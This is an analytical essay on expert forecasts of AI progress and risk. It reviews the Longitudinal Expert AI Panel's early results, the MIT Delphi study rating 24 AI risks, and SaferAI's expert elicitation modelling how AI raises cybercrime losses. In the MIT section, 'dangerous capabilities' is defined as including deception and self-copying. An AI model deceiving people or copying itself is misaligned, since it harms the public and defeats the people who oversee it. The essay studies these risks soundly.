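| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Brier score | 90th percentile | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 44.5% | 0.31 |
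| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 65.4% | 0.12 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.003 |

The official scores will take longer. Under the panel's rules, the Clay institute must credibly report a solution, and a majority of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If it also said nothing until then, the 2027 question would resolve as "no" even though the proof had come a year earlier.

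The written reasons help explain the low forecasts. Many doubters started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year. From mid-2025, that rate gives a chance of about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030, which match the median expert's figures. The training in the intelligence tournaments mainly taught forecasters to start from a base rate, but that approach failed here because the past rate came from mathematicians working without AI. Other doubters wrote that AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics. Those who gave high estimates pointed to AI's results in mathematics competitions and to a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that its researchers were close to solving one of the problems.

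One surprise doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated, but other early results are similar. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presented the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the earlier leading models had solved only one, but together they had solved three, so AI improved less than the scores suggest.

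In Wave 5, the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had raised this objection months earlier and added that many of the questions favour whoever can look up the most data. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the old baseline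 is a weakness. These results don't show AI beating the superforecasters, so the question remains open, although the experts' median of 2030 already looks late.

A Wave 9 question shows how much exact wording can affect whether an event counts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

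The forecasts about mathematics, programming and ForecastBench, like the tournament's forecasts about AI, are closer to one surprise than to three separate ones. They are still a good reason to give rapid progress more weight than the panel's early answers suggest. Wave 9 reported separate risk estimates for slow progress (2%) and rapid progress (10%), so a reader can make that adjustment without a new survey by moving from the first estimate towards the second. None of these results can settle whether 10% is itself too high or too low.

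## Rating 24 AI risks: the MIT Delphi study of 272 experts

Each survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers only a few outcomes, but a government or company deciding what to guard against may want to compare many kinds of harm. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to new weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

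### The Delphi method and its record

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. They wanted to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts (*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, 1963).

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously. They then answer it again in later rounds, after the organiser gives them a controlled summary of the group's opinions. The group's final answer is a statistic, such as the median of the last round, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement. Dalkey hoped to avoid the faults of committees, where the person who talks most has the most influence and members feel pressure to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*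 (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider.

Answers usually move closer together, and Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports pronounced convergence in most cases. But a group can agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose five panellists put the chance of some harm at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each then moves halfway towards the median just to fit in. The new answers are 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved, although the median is still 10% and nobody has learned anything. The mean has fallen from 15.4% to 12.7%, which an observer could mistake for new evidence that the risk is lower.

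Some evidence suggests that revision also improves accuracy. In 1968, RAND ran ten experiments in which university students answered about 350 almanac questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How much students changed their answers depended on how far their first answers were from the group's median and from the truth. If they had merely copied the median, distance from the truth would not have mattered. However, the students may have partly remembered some of these facts, which isn't possible with forecasts of what AI will do by 2030.

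Sackman (1974), however, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, also a RAND study. In *Delphi Critique*, Sackman pointed to considerable evidence that experts and laymen usually produce indistinguishable results. Validation studies are still scarce, according to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure help.

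Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure either. Bolger and Wright found in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists still feel pulled towards the consensus and may take another member's confidence as a sign of status. In an experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), group size affected how likely people were to change a forecast, but not how much the changes improved it. Bolger and colleagues also note that if most members share a bias, averaging their answers preserves it, and the apparent consensus can make the group more confident. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, although the rounds can clear up misunderstandings and bring out people's reasons.

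### Who took part and what they answered

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three survey rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They recruited people through direct invitations, referrals from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited directly or by referral, 163 completed the survey, so roughly 40% of the panel must have come through the form and the networks. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

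The panel had members in 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Nine worked at a leading AI company. Of the 272 people, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and read other members' comments, along with summaries written by an AI system. Some changed their minds, including one expert who raised their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to a risk from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the comments. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

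The 24 risks came from the public MIT AI Risk Repository. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency. People with relevant knowledge therefore rated each risk, but two risks may have received different ratings partly because different people rated them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

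For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart from the group that ran the study, gives an example with 20 points on the lowest level, then 30, 30, 15 and 5. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives a mean severity:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

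The five points on the top level are this rater's probability of a catastrophe, 5%.

Raters did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Both answers are conditional estimates. Governments and companies will presumably add some safeguards before 2030, so the business-as-usual estimate is not a forecast of what will happen.

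### One scale for deaths, money and democracy

A severity scale ranks levels of harm and sets a threshold for each. Saeri and colleagues adapted theirs from two existing frameworks and applied it to ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
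| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

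This scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The catastrophic level first began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought that was too low, and some kinds of harm already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left a gap below it. They decided against filling the gap with a sixth level because it would make the survey more demanding without making it much more precise. They could instead have extended "severe" to $100 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses in the gap.

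Rating different harms on one scale also implies an exchange rate between them. The catastrophic level starts at one million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The substantial level ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They consider some imprecision unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks, and propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

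The financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is much easier to reach than the million deaths that readers probably think of when they hear "catastrophic". Spread over five years, it is $20 billion a year, slightly less than the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Several panellists did this division, and one wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded $20 billion a year, which would make a catastrophe from fraud almost certain. Others may have had a single disaster in mind. Each rater gave one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm, so the published averages can't show how much of a 20% chance of catastrophe reflects deaths and how much reflects financial losses.

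The mean severity score can also be the same for raters who expect very different losses. A rater who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gives a score of 3, and so does one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". But the first expects a loss of at most $100 million, and the second expects at least $50 billion. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful to readers who care mainly about extreme losses.

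### The results and their intervals

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race to build and release AI.

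| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
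| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: three of those in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%, so false information must be between 5% and 10%. The severity scores in the table are too close to rank the risks, but the probabilities of catastrophe differ more.

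The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new set of answers at random from the raters' actual answers, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean of each set. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. It measures how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited different people of the same kind. It does not measure the range of opinion on the panel, or how far the panel might be from the truth, since it would be just as wide if every rater's answer were ten points too high.

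Individual answers varied much more than the intervals suggest. If all 120 raters answered the question on dangerous capabilities, the width of its interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since nobody could answer below zero, some raters must have answered far above the mean of 21.5%, and the median was probably lower than the mean. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They also describe the averages as summaries of belief, not of real-world frequencies, and treat 10% as a convenient reference level. Small changes to the thresholds could move some risks across that level and change the count of 18.

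The reductions under pragmatic mitigations are harder to interpret. The researchers kept the description of that scenario short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would anchor raters without meaning much to them, and they accept that raters may have imagined different policies. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, but the riskiest items also had the most room to fall. One panellist wondered whether people were simply subtracting a round five or ten points. The drop suggests that specialists think safeguards would help, but it is weak evidence of how much any particular safeguard would achieve.

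Panellists also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Disagreement about responsibility is partly about values, so better evidence might not settle it.

### Why the 18 figures cannot be combined

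It is tempting to turn 18 separate risks into one overall probability. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.90¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues don't claim this. They warn that they didn't ask the experts about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

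The categories also overlap. If AI helped somebody build a biological weapon, the disaster could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If the developer had skipped safety tests to beat a rival and regulators had not intervened, it could also count under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". Several panellists described some of the listed risks as causes of others. In the extreme case, if the same events lay behind all 18 figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest figure, 21.5%. The published averages are compatible with any probability from 21.5% upwards. Asking the whole panel for the probability of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have provided an overall estimate.

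### Specialists without a forecasting record

The researchers chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They concede that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panel received no calibration training. It also answered no seed questions, so nobody can tell which members judge uncertainty well.

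Waiting until 2030 won't make all of these estimates checkable. A death toll or a financial loss could be checked if people agreed on how much of it AI caused, but the scale also includes outcomes such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and has no rule for deciding whether they have occurred.

The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box. Even for AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might have feelings, the estimated chance of catastrophe under mitigations was still at least 5%. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and several raters said they didn't know how to apply it. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk amounted to nothing. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts for that reason, but similar guesswork could have affected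 estimates for other unfamiliar risks.

The researchers say the study's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, since estimates of 21.5% and about 2% would pass it.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, argues that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This argument could hold even if the estimates were much too high, because a 1% chance of a million deaths within five years would still justify extensive prevention. It is weaker if raters were mostly thinking of $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy, so it matters a lot that the study combines different kinds of harm on one scale.

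### Harm that would have happened anyway

A panellist who rated unequal performance, the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people, asked what the harm should be compared with. The panellist's example was a statistical estimate that overstates kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients could not get, some of them would die even without the estimate. The panellist asked whether to count all the deaths or only the additional deaths caused by the estimate.

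The instructions evidently allowed panellists to count either all the harm or only the harm AI added. The panellist who put AI-enabled scams above $20 billion a year counted the whole loss, including money criminals would have stolen by older methods. Another, rating dangerous capabilities, counted only the additional casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A third called environmental harm an already severe risk that AI made worse.

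Analysts use "uplift" to mean the change in a risk caused by the availability of AI, measured against a baseline without it. Suppose criminals use AI in scams that cost $120 billion over five years, and would have taken $90 billion without it. On the study's scale, the whole loss is catastrophic, but the uplift of $30 billion falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic.

Both numbers are useful. A bank has to cover its fraud losses whatever tools the fraudsters used, so it needs the total. A government deciding whether to restrict an AI system needs the uplift, because a restriction can't prevent harm that would happen without AI. The government would also need to consider the system's benefits. As one panellist pointed out, if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe on the study's scale even if society as a whole was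 flourishing.

Vasco Grilo raised the same problem in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate AI with them only because it is becoming part of everything. Saeri and colleagues discuss five groups of limitations, but not the missing baseline.

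Asking experts about harm from all causes, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did for catastrophes by 2100, would help, but it would not measure uplift, the harm that AI adds. AI could play a part in every large fraud of 2030 without increasing the total amount of fraud. To measure uplift, a rater would have to estimate the same harm over the same period twice, once for the world as they expect it and once for a world in which criminals, companies and governments had no access to AI. The second world is hard to imagine for a harm like the loss of a shared sense of reality. It is easier to imagine for cybercrime, because analysts have records of attacks and losses from before criminals had capable AI.

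## Estimating losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, a research organisation, used records of this kind to estimate how much AI adds to the yearly cost of cybercrime, and published the results in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' email fraud to espionage by the most capable states.

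### One large question, four small ones

Hardly anyone could say how much a particular kind of cyberattack will cost next year, so the researchers split that question into four factors:

Annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor twice, first for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, and then for one in which attackers have full use of an AI system with a stated level of ability. The numbers below are invented.

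| Factor | Without AI | Multiplied by | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Attempts each per year | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | 1.1 | $2.2 million |
| Annual loss | $20 million | 3.17 | $63 million |

Without AI, the attackers make 200 attempts a year and ten succeed. AI improves each factor by 60% or less, but because the factors multiply, the annual loss more than triples, rising by about $43 million.

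Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to divide the increase among them. Here the higher chance of success accounts for 41% of the increase (ln 1.6 / ln 3.17), the extra attempts for 35%, the extra attackers for 16% and the greater damage for 8%.

An attack usually has several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step. The 5% in the table comes from three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming that the earlier ones worked. If AI made every step only 17% more likely to work, the attack's chance of success would rise to 8%.

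Figures for the world without AI come from police and industry reports, case studies and other records, most of them from before criminals used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model. To test whether such a review catches errors, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, and suggested 60% for one that the researchers had changed from 50% to 85%. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

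All nine models measure damage in dollars, although an attack on a hospital or a power station could also kill people. Converting deaths into money requires a stated rate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses much the same method to estimate an expected yearly loss from a test of AI's abilities. It equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death, which is some 80 times the rate implied by the MIT study's threshold for a catastrophe. Comparing dollar losses from the two studies requires correcting for this difference.

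### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

Records can't show what attackers would achieve with an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so SaferAI asked experts. It used the IDEA protocol, a procedure from ecology and conservation named after the initials of its four stages. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes it as a combination of the most valuable steps from earlier protocols.

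1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and the background material, and answers privately with written reasons.
2. Discuss. The experts see how their answers compare and talk through the differences with a facilitator.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again, privately.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

The study is a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, and nobody has to agree or change an answer.

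For each estimate, the expert gives four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. For the chance of success in the example, an expert might answer 3%, 15%, 5% and 70%.

This order has two supposed advantages. First, asking for the lower and upper limits separately, before the best guess, makes the expert think about why the value might be very low and then why it might be very high. An expert who starts with a best guess may anchor on it and set the limits too close to it. Second, experts give their confidence level last, whereas most elicitations fix it in advance. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites an experiment in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and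 their 50% ranges were too wide. With the four questions, experts choose a range that seems natural to them and then judge how likely it is to contain the true value, which people do better than producing a range for a set confidence level.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared the four-question format with a three-question version that fixed the confidence level. The four-question format reduced overconfidence. This supports the format as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for asking about the limits first, because the two versions also treated confidence differently.

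### From four answers to an annual loss

An analyst can't multiply ranges as if they were single numbers, so the next step is to turn each set of answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which lies entirely between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end:

Density at p ∝ p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A computer searches for the values of α and β that best match the expert's answers. For instance, with α = 2 and β = 20, the most likely value (the mode) is 5%, but the mean is 2/22, or about 9%.

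Numbers of attackers and dollars of damage have no natural upper limit. For these the researchers use the PERT distribution, a version of the beta stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with mode m:

Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from a successful attack is $2 million, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $12 million. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 12)/6, or $3.5 million. A company that expected ten such attacks and added up the best guesses would budget $20 million, but the expected total is $35 million. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, so adding up best guesses understates the expected loss whenever damage can exceed the best guess by much more than it can fall below it.

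The values a and b are usually further apart than the expert's two limits. If the expert is only 70% confident in the range between those limits, about 30% of the fitted distribution's probability has to fall outside it.

The last step is Monte Carlo sampling, which avoids difficult algebra by repeating a simple calculation many times. Each time, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get one possible expected annual loss. The share of results above $100 million, for example, is the estimated probability that the expected annual loss exceeds that amount.

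Drawing every factor from the same expert matters because people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about several things at once. In the example without AI, suppose one expert expects two attempts per attacker and a 2.5% chance of success, while another expects six attempts and 7.5%. Their estimates imply annual losses of $5 million and $45 million, with a mean of $25 million. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine one expert's attempts with the other's success rate and get $15 million, a loss that neither expects. The mean would fall to $20 million, and results of $5 million and $45 million would become rarer.

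Experts give ranges for averages, such as the average damage per success, so the spread of the resulting distribution reflects their uncertainty about the expected annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. Its 95th percentile is therefore not the loss that would be exceeded in one year out of 20, which is the figure an insurer would want. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

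### The pilot: two groups, two answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a single factor nine months before the main study. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal gang attacking a large company would succeed in making the malicious software it needed. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

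The researchers described AI systems of different abilities using Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle comes with a measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the gang's chance of success with help from an AI system that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

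Nine of the 20 people invited attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question. The averages for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. The table shows each group's average final estimate, calculated from the published answers.

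| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

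The groups' disagreement is more interesting than either range. Members of Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, in which many connected things can go wrong. Both groups had the same material, and neither disputed the puzzles themselves. As the researchers note, the greatest uncertainty may be about which tests are relevant outside the laboratory, and more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

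Discussion probably brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the two groups further apart. One member of Group B started at 75% on the easiest puzzle and ended at 30%. Another wrote, on the hardest puzzle, that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about difficulty and more about realism. With so few people, a single group might have settled on either view.

Presenting the puzzles in order of difficulty may also have pushed the estimates up, because some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. Others doubted that the time a puzzle takes is a good measure of its difficulty, since a tedious puzzle can also take a long time. Group A's average fell at the third puzzle partly for that reason.

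### The main study

For the main study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal gang extorts money from small businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range, a confidence level and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. They then had to revise their estimates after a discussion led by superforecasters. SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

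Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense given how much they disagreed. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's would normally have reason to give a wide range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between how wide a range was and how far the best guess was from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the best guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

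This check measures consistency and doesn't measure calibration. An expert who knows something the others don't may be right to be confident in an estimate that differs from theirs, and the whole group could be wrong. Other mistakes are easier to interpret. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer on one factor for all five levels of AI ability.

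Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100%. A 40% chance of success can rise at most two and a half times, whereas the number of attackers could rise a hundredfold. Because the loss estimate is a product of four factors, the factor with the widest disagreement adds the most uncertainty to it. Better evidence on attackers and damage would therefore help more than another round of questions about success rates. Cooke's kind of seed question would also be easiest to write for these quantities.

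For the scenario that people estimated, a minority of very high results dominated the mean annual loss with AI, raising it above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

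The two exceptions were espionage by top state agencies and extortion of large companies, where the estimated loss fell. Part of the explanation the language models generated was that current AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the models' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which can lower the mean by itself. In the earlier example, a range of 1 to 12 with a mode of 2 had a mean of 3.5. If the estimate with AI had a mode of 2.2 and a range of 1 to 4, its mean would be 2.3, so AI would appear to cut the damage by a third even though the best guess had risen.

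The researchers "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" and suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Their caution about the dollar figures is sensible, but the comparisons need nearly as much caution, because the shape of a range helped turn an increase into a decrease.

These estimates also differ from a forecast because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve in response. The nine scenarios are narrow because experts found vague ones impossible to estimate, so adding up their losses would not give the total cost of cybercrime.

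SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, and the comparison will be difficult. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion, which would reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need extra safeguards. The range is too wide for anyone to be sure that such a rise had happened. A large change in one type of attack might be easier to see, and the researchers hope that security companies would notice it in their own records.

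### Would one large question work better?

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that the small questions were worth asking and proposed showing cybersecurity experts a new AI system, describing everything it can do, and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. The four factors affect one another in ways that a fixed multiplication leaves out. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence or governments will step in. Experts asked about total damage can take all this into account.

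Jakub Krys, a co-author of the main study, replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about. He cited a textbook that refers to three older studies in which breaking a quantity into parts improved the estimates. He also argued that people asked one broad question may each imagine a different scenario. But he accepted that the gain might be lost when the analyst combines the answers, and said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they cannot represent how attackers and defenders react.

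The commenter's strongest point was that if experts agree on every small question but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement. In the pilot, one narrow question produced averages of 38% and 72%, so narrow questions don't seem to guarantee agreement either.

Asking experts to estimate annual damage directly, as well as to estimate the inputs to the calculation, would show how much the method affects the result. If the direct estimate were five times the calculated one, the researchers could ask what the calculation had left out. Krys said that SaferAI would like to do this but had lacked the time and money. Asking the nine experts one extra question would have been a start, and would have taken little of either.

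### When AI outgrows the benchmark

If estimates are tied to a benchmark, experts don't have to be surveyed again for each new AI system. They estimate once how much loss each level of ability would lead to, and anyone can then look up a new system's score and find the estimated loss.

A study of biological risk shows how useful conditional estimates can be. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected that to take until after 2030, but the researchers ran the test and found that AI had already done it. The panel was badly wrong about timing, but its conditional estimate was ready to use, at least for that one condition.

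The advantage lasts only while AI systems still get clearly different scores on the benchmark. Murray and colleagues therefore required benchmarks on which the best systems scored well below the maximum. They chose Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws) from more than 20 candidates. By October 2025, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. An earlier system had solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, so the share of Cybench solved had more than quadrupled in about a year and a half.

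Once systems solve every task on a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable. Suppose experts linked a perfect score to the $63 million loss in the first example. Two later systems both get perfect scores, but one can also plan and run a long attack without help. The model assigns $63 million to both. For the stronger system, that figure is at best a lower limit, and the experts' answers don't show how much higher the loss might be. The model can also overestimate the loss if developers have tuned a system to the test.

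The commenter made a similar complaint about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose likely effect seemed hard to judge from its benchmark scores. Elicitations that don't use a benchmark can become outdated just as quickly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* draws on a 2025 survey, conducted before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so its respondents could not take that model into account.

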